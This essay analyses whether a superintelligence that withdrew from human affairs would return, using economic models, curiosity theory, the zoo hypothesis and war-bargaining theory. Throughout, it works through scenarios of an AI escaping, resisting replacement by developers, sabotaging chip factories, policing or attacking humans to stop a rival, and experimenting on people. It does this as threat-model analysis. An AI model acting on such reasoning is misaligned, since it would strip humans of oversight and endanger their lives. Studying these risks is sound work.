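In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a revision of his 2025 paper, the economist Henry Thompson models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and from the start it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson then removes humanity's protections one after another.

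At first people can still punish theft, for example by fining the superintelligence or limiting its electricity. They will do so only if punishing it harms them less than the theft would. If losing the zinc would harm them by 10 and punishment would harm them by 4, the threat is credible and the superintelligence buys the zinc. If punishment would harm them by 15, they put up with the theft, so the superintelligence steals it. The threat of punishment would probably stop protecting people once the superintelligence was self-sufficient.

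Next, Thompson imagines a superintelligence that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. If it takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient superintelligence would therefore take only a little so that people stay. The threat of leaving protects workers and movable equipment, but not fields or sunlight, which people can't take with them. The rivals also have to stay close enough for people to reach, so these superintelligences haven't separated from human affairs.

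In the third version there is only one superintelligence and people have nowhere to go. If it takes everything now, they will produce much less later, so it may do better by taxing them. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything in the first year, *s* the smaller amount it can steal in each later year, and *T* the amount it can collect every year in tax. With a discount factor of *δ*, taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). It taxes if

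*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. Then the superintelligence taxes if *δ* is at least two thirds. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth only 80 and stealing 110. (The condition for skimming in the second version has the same form.)

Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend for safety, could make a powerful AI more destructive. His patient superintelligence would treat people much as beekeepers treat bees. Beekeepers take some of the honey and, as a commenter on Lermen's post notes, care about the bees mostly to the extent that it is useful. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers a slave-owner who gives slaves food and health care to get more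 work out of them. He counts this as avoiding catastrophe, which is a lenient standard.

His third version also leaves out the option of replacing the people with machines, as humans did with most working horses. Suppose machines on the same land would yield 60 a year after a one-off expense of 100. With *δ* at 0.9, replacing the people would be worth 600 − 100 = 500, more than the 400 from taxing them. Thompson would answer that a superintelligence might prefer to use its computing power on interstellar engineering and leave zinc to people. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it holds only while machines are scarce.

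### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last version, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many others have claims on the same zinc. It therefore has no reason to protect future production. Thompson adapts this version from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the superintelligence steals it. They foresee this and produce only enough to live on. Now there is so little to steal that stealing is worse than ignoring them, because the machines it would use could do something more valuable elsewhere. The superintelligence can still get zinc by paying in advance and waiting for people to make it. Let *E<sub>a</sub>* be what the trade is worth to it, *I<sub>a</sub>* what it gets by ignoring people, and *β* its discount factor over the wait. It trades if *βE<sub>a</sub>*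 is at least *I<sub>a</sub>*, or

*β* ≥ *I<sub>a</sub>*/*E<sub>a</sub>*.

If trading with people is worth 50 to the superintelligence and ignoring them is worth 40, it trades when *β* is at least 0.8. If it gets better at doing without their zinc, so that ignoring them is worth 48, it trades only when *β* is at least 0.96.

Thompson concludes that people could get even this superintelligence to trade with them by threatening to produce nothing. But the game ends when they deliver the zinc, so it leaves out the possibility that the superintelligence, being stronger, could then take back what it paid.

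### When it would leave people alone

Something like separation can occur only in the last version, where Thompson's superintelligence has the option of ignoring people. It ignores them when they produce too little to be worth robbing and trade is worth too little to wait for. If they produce a large surplus, it always steals, so the separation lasts only while people stay poor.

Patience also makes separation less likely. A superintelligence that had left Earth would presumably be patient, with a high *β*. At a *β* of 0.99, it would ignore people only if trading with them was less than about 1% better for it than ignoring them.

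Human wealth might also grow after the separation. Suppose people own goods that are worth 10 to the superintelligence, and taking them would cost it 25. If the value of the goods grows by 3% a year, it will exceed the cost of taking them after about 31 years. If that cost also halves every ten years, this will happen after about nine years.

But technology that makes stealing cheaper would probably make mining cheaper too. Stolen zinc would be worth no more to a superintelligence than the cost of producing its own. If that cost also halved every decade, the two effects would cancel out, and the time until stealing became worthwhile would again be 31 years. If its mines improved faster than its methods of theft, human zinc might never be worth stealing. A commenter on Lermen's post similarly argues that supplying mosquitoes with cattle blood might be cheaper than eradicating them, if they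 could agree to stop biting. Anyone who expects technology to make eradication the cheaper choice has to explain why it wouldn't make the blood cheaper as well.

This is a good reason to think that ordinary human products would become less tempting over time, even if people made far more of them. It doesn't apply to sunlight or to land near other useful land, because a superintelligence can't manufacture more of either.

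Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that wants nothing people have. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from people but might still harm them through pollution, and that they might bribe it to stop. The greater the harm, he argues, the greater their incentive to find a way to pay. But people can only bribe it with something it wants, so a superintelligence that wants nothing they have would be the hardest to bribe.

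### Would growth still need people?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what human work would be worth once AI could do all of it. He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless the supply of bottleneck work also grows or its price rises without limit. Bottleneck work probably includes energy and food production. The economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality.

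Restrepo assumes that computers can do every task with some finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He proves that, under these assumptions, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work. If AI left some bottleneck tasks to people, as Ricardo's example might suggest, AI's part of the work would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size. The human part would then limit overall growth until AI took it on too.

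If all work is bottleneck work, total output approaches

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *L*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *L* is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's labour, and *A* is output per unit of computing power. Workers earn the value of the computing power they save, so their share of income is *L*/(*Q* + *L*). Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, which makes *L* about 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> for eight billion people. He puts today's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> in total. On those figures, people would be extremely valuable to a young AI economy. Computers would draw level after about 23 doublings, and after another 23 people would contribute about one part in eight million.

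Human wages wouldn't fall to zero. Restrepo even finds that total wages would be higher than before AI, because otherwise people could set up a "no-AGI zone" and live as they used to. Such a zone would closely resemble the human side of a separation. He admits that the argument fails if land or other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He adds that people would own those resources and could collect rent, but a superintelligence might not respect their ownership.

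*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) identifies two ways in which demand for human labour could last. Some essential physical task might be impossible to automate, or computing power might stop growing before it was worth automating everything. The first wouldn't apply to a self-sufficient superintelligence's own industry, which by definition runs without human labour. The second is more plausible, since the speed of light limits growth, but by the time growth stopped, using the nearest spare machine might take far fewer resources than using a worker on Earth.

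In *Discussion*, another reply to Restrepo, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite an estimate that people would remain the cheaper choice for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. That could keep a superintelligence dependent on people for longer. They also doubt that any amount of computing power could replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. That example is different, because athletes' work is valuable only to an audience that wants to watch humans.

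### Goods that only people could supply

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that buyers will pay extra for goods with proof of human origin as machine-made goods become cheap. No machine can make a human-made chair, so a superintelligence that wanted one would have to get it from a person. But the buyers in this forecast are people with money and attention to spare, and a superintelligence has no particular reason to share their tastes. The work left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, also depends on customers who like horses, and there is only enough of it for a fraction of the horses that once worked.

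Legal title is valuable to a buyer who expects somebody to enforce it. A superintelligence that no court could constrain would have little use for a deed to a zinc mine. Several superintelligences might still honour human deeds among themselves if that was easier than fighting over each mine. People could then sell their land, but only once. Lermen worries about an AI that legally buys up crucial resources until nothing is left for anyone else.

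A superintelligence couldn't take people's consent by force, because forced consent isn't consent. It would have reason to trade for consent only if it had a goal or a rule that required people's agreement. Even then, it might find it easier to talk people into agreeing than to offer them anything in return.

A superintelligence that wanted biological material from humans might need to collect it only once, because cells grow in culture and a DNA sequence can be copied indefinitely. Only information that people kept producing would give it a lasting reason to pay attention to them.

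Authenticity and consent are therefore the things a superintelligence is most likely to keep wanting from humans, though whether it wants either depends on its values. To test for a preference for authenticity, researchers could give AI agents a budget and a task with no human customer, then offer them a human-made part and an identical, cheaper machine-made one. Agents that kept paying extra as the price difference grew would show that they value human work. To test for consent, researchers could see whether agents still asked an owner's permission, and accepted a refusal, when nobody could enforce it. Valuing human work would be evidence against a lasting separation, since it gives an AI a reason to keep dealing with people, while accepting a refusal would be evidence for one.

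In the wider economy, the figure to track would be how much AI-run firms buy from people for their own use, excluding anything they resell to people. If Restrepo is right, these purchases should shrink towards zero as a share of the firms' spending. That decline would remove one reason for a superintelligence to come back, but also a reason to keep its human suppliers alive.

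## Would curiosity about humans bring it back?

A superintelligence that didn't want anything people make might still want to learn about people. It could study them without trading with them or asking their permission, and what it did would depend on why it wanted to learn about them.

### Wanting to know and needing to know

An agent may value knowledge for its own sake or seek it only as a means to other goals. In "Curiosity Isn't Convergent", from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would most likely gather information only because it was useful. It would estimate how useful a piece of information would be and look for it when that justified the time and resources required. It might still dig up an odd patch of soil for no obvious reason, because it had learned from experience that odd things sometimes matter.

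Suppose such a superintelligence is planning how its probes should behave if they meet aliens. It sees a 1% chance that studying how people treat strangers would lead it to a better plan, and the better plan would be worth 500 units. The study is then worth 5 units. If visiting Earth takes resources worth 8 units, the superintelligence stays away. If a visit takes 3 units' worth, it comes once and has no reason to return to study the same question.

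A useful investigation can still be enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every kind, then switch permanently to the best one and abruptly lose interest in new ones.

An AI that valued understanding people for its own sake would keep studying them after the knowledge had stopped being useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. That makes sense if the AI values curiosity only for its results, but an AI that values the discoveries themselves has as much reason to keep the drive as to keep any other goal.

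### A reward for saved bits

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) presents a formal theory of curiosity as a goal in itself. It describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it, using any regularity it finds. Because the Sun rises every day, for example, the agent can use a short code for daylight instead of storing each morning in full. Whenever it finds a shorter encoding, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved, and it chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

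He calls data more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits that observer needs to encode it. If *B* is the beauty of the data at time *t*, its interestingness *I* is the rate at which *B* is rising:

*I* ∝ *∂B*/*∂t*.

Suppose the agent has a record of grain prices in a human town, which takes 1,000 bits to store in full.

| What the agent learns | Bits needed afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prices follow a weekly market | 600 | 400 |
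| Prices fall after a good harvest | 450 | 150 |
| Prices rise before holidays | 430 | 20 |
| Nothing more | 430 | 0 |

The agent is now bored, although it still can't predict 430 bits of the record. Those bits are accidents, and it expects to learn nothing from them. A screen of random static would bore it for the same reason. A dark room would also bore it, because it could soon predict everything there.

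In Schmidhuber's theory, an agent also loses interest in data that is harder to compress than other data. A superintelligence might therefore lose interest in people long before it fully understood them, because it could learn faster from something else. Its interest could revive if the alternatives ran out, or if a better method of learning revealed patterns it had missed. But since it would have stored everything, it could look for those patterns in its records before returning to Earth.

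In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber says he expects AIs to be fascinated at first by life and by their own origins in human civilisation. Once they understand these things, he expects them to lose interest and turn to one another instead. He thinks this gives people "some sort of protection through lack of interest", at least in the long run.

That protection wouldn't cover side effects such as the loss of sunlight, and it would begin only after the AIs lost their fascination with humans. The period before then may be the most dangerous. Human scholarship is a poor guide to how long it would last, because a superintelligence would learn much faster than classicists, who have studied Rome for centuries and still have more to learn.

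### "More interesting than rocks"

Elon Musk draws nearly the opposite conclusion from curiosity. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he proposed making its AI as curious as possible, and Fortune (2023) summarised his hope as a machine that would find humans more amusing than rocks in space. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that such an AI would probably preserve humanity, because eliminating it would yield only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would never see how humanity might have developed.

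Patel objected that people might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would be dull. Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million different kinds.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise much the same objection as Patel in two pieces from If Anyone Builds It. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that even an AI that found humans interesting would know far more interesting ways to use their matter and energy. It might build other minds to study, for example. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they respond similarly to xAI's plan, arguing that happy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

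*Taking the AI's Perspective*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, answers Schmidhuber with a specific alternative. An AI could build devices that each turn a short hidden number, or seed, into a long stream of apparently random data and then reveal the seed. If a 100-bit seed produced a million bits, learning the seed would let the AI compress the stream by about 999,900 bits. Yudkowsky raised this alternative with Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009.

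Schmidhuber's own figures strengthen the objection. He estimates that a person's senses take in about 10<sup>5</sup> bits a second, so eight billion people take in about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup>. About 30 Nvidia H100 chips can read data from their memory at that rate. An AI that wanted only to save bits could therefore save more with a few racks of computers than by observing all of humanity. Its designers could refuse to reward it for solving puzzles it had set itself, but it would then have reason to look for puzzles the rule didn't quite cover.

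Musk's argument is stronger if the AI values variety. Suppose each additional kind of puzzle machine interests it less than the one before. With a solar system full of machines, it might gain more by keeping the only human civilisation than by using Earth to make slightly more machines. Patel's million kinds of robot do little to weaken this argument, because the AI could have the robots as well as the humans. The argument then depends less on people being the most interesting use of matter than on their being different enough from everything else the AI has.

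Nobody knows how to give an AI that kind of curiosity reliably. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines training an AI by rewarding it whenever it seems curious. The AI explores lost cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons, but it has learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it empties the solar system so that no uncertainty about those positions remains.

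Musk has also suggested that AI might ignore people. According to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*, a Chinese-language report on an interview broadcast in October 2026, he compared humans to chimpanzees, which people don't usually go into the forest to control. He still hopes that a curious AI would prefer to see humanity develop and spread to other planets. That is different from hoping to be ignored, because an AI that took as little notice of people as most people take of chimpanzees would be unlikely to follow humanity's progress.

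If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people would bore a superintelligence, it would have less reason to come back and study them, but it also wouldn't have curiosity as a reason to spare their planet.

### Watching, simulating and intervening

The least intrusive way to study people would be to watch from a distance. A telescope on the Moon would have to be about 230 metres across to make out objects a metre wide in visible light. One in the asteroid belt, at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would have to be about 180 kilometres across, though an array of smaller telescopes could do the same job. But telescopes couldn't show what happens indoors or pick up messages passing through optical fibres.

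Watching people through a telescope would end informational separation, but it wouldn't count as re-engagement, because the watcher would do nothing to them. Putting instruments in their homes or computer networks would count as re-engagement. People might not notice either kind of observation. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) reviews proposals that alien technology could be sitting undetected in the asteroid belt, and treats deliberate concealment by an advanced civilisation as untestable.

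A superintelligence could also simulate people. Alexander doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. He suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand humans, learn the basic principles, and run simulations. Some could be as crude as the computer game SimCity, which models residents as little more than a set of preferences about traffic.

Detailed simulations might be feasible too. Using Restrepo's chosen estimate of the brain's computation, replicating everyone's mental work with chips no more efficient than an H100 would require about 6,000 terawatts, roughly a thirtieth of the sunlight Earth receives. A superintelligence with a Dyson swarm could therefore simulate everyone with less power than it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

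To simulate human society, a superintelligence would first need good data, and collecting them could mean scanning or dissecting people. Doing that even once would be re-engagement. Afterwards, it could study the simulation without any survivors noticing. But the simulated society would soon diverge from the real one as small errors grew. The simulation could show how societies like ours tend to behave, but the superintelligence would have to keep watching the real society to learn what happened to it.

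A curious superintelligence could learn faster by intervening than by watching. Schmidhuber's agent chooses experiments, so it wouldn't wait for informative events to happen. If it wanted to know whether hunger causes wars, it could take a set of similar regions and ruin the harvest in half of them. Alexander notes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is usually bad for the flies, and imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Any such experiment would count as re-engaging with humans, though people who saw only a drought might not realise that anyone had caused it.

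### The zoo hypothesis

An observer that wanted to know how people develop on their own would have a reason not to intervene. John Ball offered a similar explanation for why people have not met any aliens in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), suggesting that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and that it has set Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes his prediction that people will never find the keepers, because the keepers don't want to be found and have the technology to make sure of it.

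*Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) describes several versions of the zoo hypothesis. In the strictest, Earth is entirely off limits. In others, a few alien scientists study people discreetly, meddle occasionally, or treat the planet as a laboratory experiment. Curiosity could motivate any of these, so it doesn't by itself explain why an observer would choose the strictest. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) mentions that aliens might also stay away because they think humans are too primitive, or because they think it is dangerous to interfere with a civilisation at this stage. Either motive might keep them away after they had lost interest in humans.

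The zoo hypothesis is hard to test. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) discusses a website that invites any aliens already watching us to get in touch, for example by email. A reply would be very informative, but we would learn little from silence, since aliens with a rule against contact wouldn't answer.

The hypothesis also requires every civilisation to cooperate. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) treats deliberate hiding as the most plausible explanation for the silence if technological civilisations have been common, but finds no reason to expect them all to follow the same rules. A single superintelligence would not need others to cooperate.

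People would have built the superintelligence, watched it leave, and perhaps reorganised their politics or religions around its absence. It could therefore never observe how humanity would have developed without it, so it would have less reason to hide than Ball's aliens do. It might still avoid disturbing people further, but that wouldn't necessarily make it kind. To protect its observations, it might let an epidemic kill a billion people and step in only if everyone was about to die.

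### What a living society would add

Musk's best point is that a living society keeps producing information. In Schmidhuber's theory, though, new information isn't enough to keep an agent interested. Because the agent already knows the patterns in grain prices, it could compress the next 1,000 bits of them to about 430 from the start. It would learn nothing and receive no reward. If the town adopted a new currency or began rationing grain, the agent would have something to learn again. A society that kept changing would therefore stay interesting for longer than one that repeated itself, but wars and collapses would count as change too.

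A human civilisation would also be hard to replace. Suppose a superintelligence would give up 1 unit of resources by leaving Earth alone, but would need 10,000 units to recreate a comparable civilisation later. If it would be willing to spend that much when it wanted one, it should leave Earth alone as long as it sees more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting one later. This gives a curious superintelligence good reason to be careful, since it can't know in advance everything it will later find interesting.

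Records weaken the argument that curiosity would bring it back, because it could study them instead. Schmidhuber's estimate implies that a lifetime of sensory input amounts to about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or nearly 40 terabytes. Ten billion 30-terabyte hard drives could hold that much for everyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued its history might preserve human brains, or keep a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run copies of the people in the file, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending.

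No record can contain history that has not happened yet, so a superintelligence that wanted to know how this particular civilisation would turn out would have to keep it going. If the superintelligence only wanted to understand civilisations in general, its records and simulations might be enough.

### Fading or lasting interest

Researchers could test which kind of curiosity AI agents have by giving them free time in a simulated world. The world would contain a society that occasionally changed its customs, a complete recording of that society's past, and a machine that produced endless puzzles. If the agents watched the society only while their predictions about it were improving, then moved on to the puzzles, that would suggest their interest in humans would fade too. If they kept watching without learning anything new, that would suggest a more lasting interest.

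The researchers could then charge a small fee to keep the society running. An agent that already had the recording and still paid would care about the society's future, while one that let the society stop would have treated it as a source of data. The researchers could also let the agents interfere. If an agent paid and never interfered, that would be the best evidence that curiosity could support a lasting separation. Evidence against a lasting separation would be an agent that paid and then staged famines.

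Language models might pay attention to a human-like society merely because they were trained on human writing, which is full of such societies. Repeating the test with societies unlike any in that writing would help to rule this out.

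## Would it return to stop humans from building a rival?

A superintelligence that wanted nothing from Earth and had lost interest in its people could still have a reason to stop them from building a rival. The rival could attack it or compete with it for the solar system. This is probably the best reason to expect a superintelligence to return, because it applies even to one with modest goals.

### An AI in the woods

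In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and doesn't bother anyone. He writes that OpenAI would call this a failure and build a new AI, and that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would keep going. Because developers would keep replacing AIs that did little, he doesn't expect all superintelligences to be easygoing.

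Replacing the AI that left adds risk even if that AI never finds out. Suppose each superintelligence has a 90% chance of withdrawing harmlessly, and people build ten in a row because each one leaves. The chance that all ten withdraw harmlessly is about 35%.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence would also have reason to stop people from building the next one. People alone might stand no chance against it, but another superintelligence might. His argument, applied to a superintelligence that has left, needs four premises:

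- People who have built one superintelligence can build another.
- They will want to, because the one that left no longer works for them.
- The new one could threaten the one that left.
- Preventing its construction would take less effort than fighting it later.

### Would people build another?

People could almost certainly build another superintelligence unless the first had destroyed or seized their chip factories. They would still have the research behind the first one and would know that it had worked.

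Humans might not want to build a rival. Watching a superintelligence leave could frighten governments into banning further attempts, especially if many people had died before it left. But a ban would have to hold everywhere. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, argues that states might go to war while one of them is close to building a superintelligence, partly because they couldn't trust one another to keep an agreement. If the first superintelligence left, the race to build one could start again.

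In the comments on *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, mkualquiera accepts that separation depends on people not building more superintelligences. mkualquiera thinks the best outcome would be to keep only AI tools that can't improve themselves into superintelligences, but that somebody is almost guaranteed to create one by accident eventually. If so, people could sincerely promise not to build a rival and still break the promise.

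### How much protection would a head start give?

A rival would be most dangerous soon after the first superintelligence left. Suppose the first leaves with 1 terawatt of industry and doubles it every year. If people build a rival one year later and give it a tenth of the energy they now use, both will have 2 terawatts. If people wait ten years, the first will have about 1,000 terawatts, 500 times as much as the rival.

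After about 48 years, the first superintelligence would be using all the Sun's light. Even if a rival could use all the sunlight that normally reaches Earth, it would have less than one two-billionth of the first one's power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a dominant AI could spare humanity using few of its resources. That argument assumes the AI has this kind of advantage, including over any future threats from people.

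But a rival might not need to outbuild the first superintelligence if it could take control of the first one's machines. If those machines all ran the same software, a single flaw might be enough. A rival could also send probes to stars the first hadn't reached, and grow there. A head start alone wouldn't protect against either danger, but the first could use it to vary its software and send out its own probes early.

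A superintelligence with satiable goals would have less reason to return for resources, but if it stopped growing, it would be easier for a rival to overpower. If it ran on 1 gigawatt, a rival that started with 2 terawatts would have 2,000 times as much power. To protect itself, the superintelligence could try to hide or prevent people from ever building the rival.

Even equals could avoid conflict, since the rival might also want to leave and be willing to settle somewhere else. But the first superintelligence wouldn't yet know what the rival wanted when it had to decide whether to intervene.

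### Watching, limiting, sabotaging and conquering

The least intrusive response would be passive monitoring that takes few resources, which is what mkualquiera expects. A departed superintelligence could look for the heat from large data centres from a distance, since a data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity gives off about a gigawatt of heat. This would leave human economies and governments alone, but it might miss a small or well-hidden project, and it wouldn't stop anyone from building a rival.

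The superintelligence could instead limit how much computing power people could have. People could still farm, trade and govern themselves in most respects, so the economic separation would survive, but not the political one. The limit might also have to become stricter as methods improved. Suppose building a superintelligence takes a million of today's chips, and better methods halve that number every year. After 20 years, one chip would be enough. There is presumably a minimum, but nobody knows what it is.

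Sabotage would affect fewer people. For example, wrecking ASML's factory and the lithography machines already in use could set back advanced chipmaking by years, and people might not realise it was sabotage. But if the superintelligence did this whenever people came close to building a rival, it would be enforcing an unannounced limit on computing.

Conquest would end the separation. Soares thinks an indifferent AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to build a monitoring system that people couldn't evade. A commenter on his post replied that several superintelligent police for every person would use little energy compared with human bodies. Even at a kilowatt per person, the police would need 8 terawatts, about 2 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

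That is a good reply for a superintelligence that has had time to grow. But 8 terawatts is eight times the power that the superintelligence in the example has when it leaves, and less than 1% of what it has after ten years of doubling. The early years are therefore dangerous because a rival could still catch up and policing people would take a large share of the superintelligence's resources. In his reply to Soares, Christiano also says that a weak AI might find it hard to make sure humans weren't a threat without killing them.

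The risk that remained after policing could matter more than the energy the police used. If a rival still had a one-in-a-billion chance of taking everything, the expected loss would be a billionth of what the superintelligence had, nearly 50,000 times what the police needed. A superintelligence indifferent to people would compare that loss with the risks of a war. One that cared slightly about people might accept the remaining risk, but only if it valued their survival at more than a billionth of its resources.

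Fear of a rival is therefore a strong reason to expect the superintelligence to police humans, but a weaker reason to expect it to exterminate them once it is well established.

### A commitment problem

People and a superintelligence might both prefer an agreement to a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how two rational sides can fight anyway. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is always some way of dividing them that both would prefer to fighting. But the sides have a commitment problem if one of them could later gain by breaking the agreement.

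Suppose that people and a superintelligence that still depends on their chips are bargaining over resources worth 1 unit a year. Both value a unit next year at 90% of a unit this year, so the resources are worth 10 units in total. If they fight this year, people have a 60% chance of winning everything. From next year on, their chance will be only 20%. Each side loses 1 unit if they fight.

| | Value to humans | Value to superintelligence |
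|---|---|---|
| War this year | 5 | 3 |
| Humans get 60% every year | 6 | 4 |
| Humans get everything this year, then 10% a year | 1.9 | 8.1 |

Both sides would do better with the 60% agreement than with a war. But by next year, a war would be worth only 1 unit to people, the same as getting 10% a year forever. The superintelligence could then offer them just 10%, and they could do no better. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would get only 1.9 units in total, less than they would expect from attacking now, so they attack.

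In general, let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the superintelligence's chance of winning now, *p*<sub>2</sub> its chance from next year on, *δ* the discount factor and *c* what war costs people. They attack now if

*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − *δ*)<sup>2</sup>.

In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01. People would attack even if the superintelligence's chance of winning rose only from 40% to 46%.

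Fearon stresses that the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker, not because it expects to be attacked later. This can happen even if neither side misunderstands the other, but his model assumes that the stronger side takes all it can get. A superintelligence that really wanted to leave might demand nothing, though it would have trouble proving this beforehand.

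The superintelligence has its own reason to act before it is replaced. Bengio and colleagues argue that a self-preserving AI that expects its developers to replace it might act against them even if it isn't sure to succeed. An AI that planned to withdraw from human affairs could expect its developers to replace it.

The model has some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. He thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

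### After the superintelligence has left

Once the superintelligence is secure, it becomes the side that stands to lose by waiting. Suppose it has a 99% chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 60% chance once people had a rival on their side. If the resources at stake yield 1 unit a year, and it values each year at 99% of the year before, they are worth 100 units in total. Attacking now is then worth 98 units to it, after subtracting 1 unit for the losses of war. Waiting is worth at most about 59, even if people give it everything in the meantime.

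This assumes the rival is certain to appear, but people could decide not to build one. Fearon notes that a side that is growing stronger can have reason to limit its strength, since this may prevent an attack. If people could prove they weren't building a rival, the superintelligence would have much less reason to return.

Giving up strength has its own dangers. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press them for more. People who gave up their advanced chips would likewise have less power to resist the next demand.

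The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's ideas to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AIs about as powerful as humanity and leaves out much stronger ones, because models of bargaining don't apply when one side is far more powerful, as when people step on anthills. His analysis therefore best fits the period before a superintelligence leaves, or a later one in which people have a rival AI to fight for them.

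Goldstein thinks such a war is a serious risk, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. They might disagree because people underestimate the AIs or because either side bluffs. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources and each side thought it had a 70% chance of victory, each would expect to end up with 56% of them, so no division could satisfy both. A distant superintelligence that found no sign of a rival would have a similar problem, because people might have hidden one.

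He also expects sudden jumps in AI capabilities, which are harder to bargain over than gradual changes. Agreeing on whether AIs may improve themselves would be especially difficult, because any compromise that allowed some improvement would also shift power to the AIs. He recommends limiting increases in AI capabilities and finding better ways to measure them.

Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs lack obvious places to stop fighting. Human armies can agree to stop at a coastline, for example, but AIs may have no territory, and their computers may be inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. Separation would provide an even clearer boundary, since millions of kilometres of empty space lie between Earth and the asteroid belt. This could help prevent quarrels over land, but people could build a rival without crossing the boundary.

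### Promises and forced integration

mkualquiera proposes that people and the first superintelligence reach an understanding about separation, with commitments from both sides. They would agree not to interfere with each other's resources and set up channels for settling disputes over boundaries. People would avoid building new superintelligences to serve the human economy. mkualquiera thinks such an attempt would create either a competitor for the first superintelligence's resources or, if people lost control, a hostile AI shaped by its resistance to them.

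mkualquiera also warns against forcing the first superintelligence to stay in the human economy. It would then have to compete with people for the resources they need. It might follow its rules to the letter while defeating their purpose, and eventually break out more violently than it would have left. Meanwhile, competing countries might build their own supposedly controlled superintelligences.

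This is a reasonable warning about trying to hold a superintelligence that is already strong enough to escape. It is a weaker argument for letting a system leave while people can still switch it off, because they would give up their best means of enforcing any agreement. Bengio and colleagues expect any deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until it can take over. They argue that agreements between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, as with two countries that could destroy each other with nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that was sure of winning might not have that reason to keep an agreement.

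After a superintelligence left, the ability to build a rival might be the only leverage people had over it. But threatening to build one could provoke the attack they were trying to prevent.

The superintelligence could also reduce people's desire for a rival by helping them. mkualquiera suggests that it might occasionally solve a pandemic or a climate disaster as a low-effort precaution against desperate people interfering with it. This seems more likely to work than a promise alone, because both sides would benefit from continuing the arrangement. But the superintelligence would have to re-engage with humans to some extent, and people who had received one cure might still want an AI that would give them the rest.

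Promises would be more useful if each side could check the other's intentions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AIs might use interpretability tools, which reveal how a model works internally, to make their commitments verifiable. People would probably need a very capable AI to check a superintelligence this way, and the superintelligence might reasonably see that AI as the beginning of a rival.

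### Would it respect human property?

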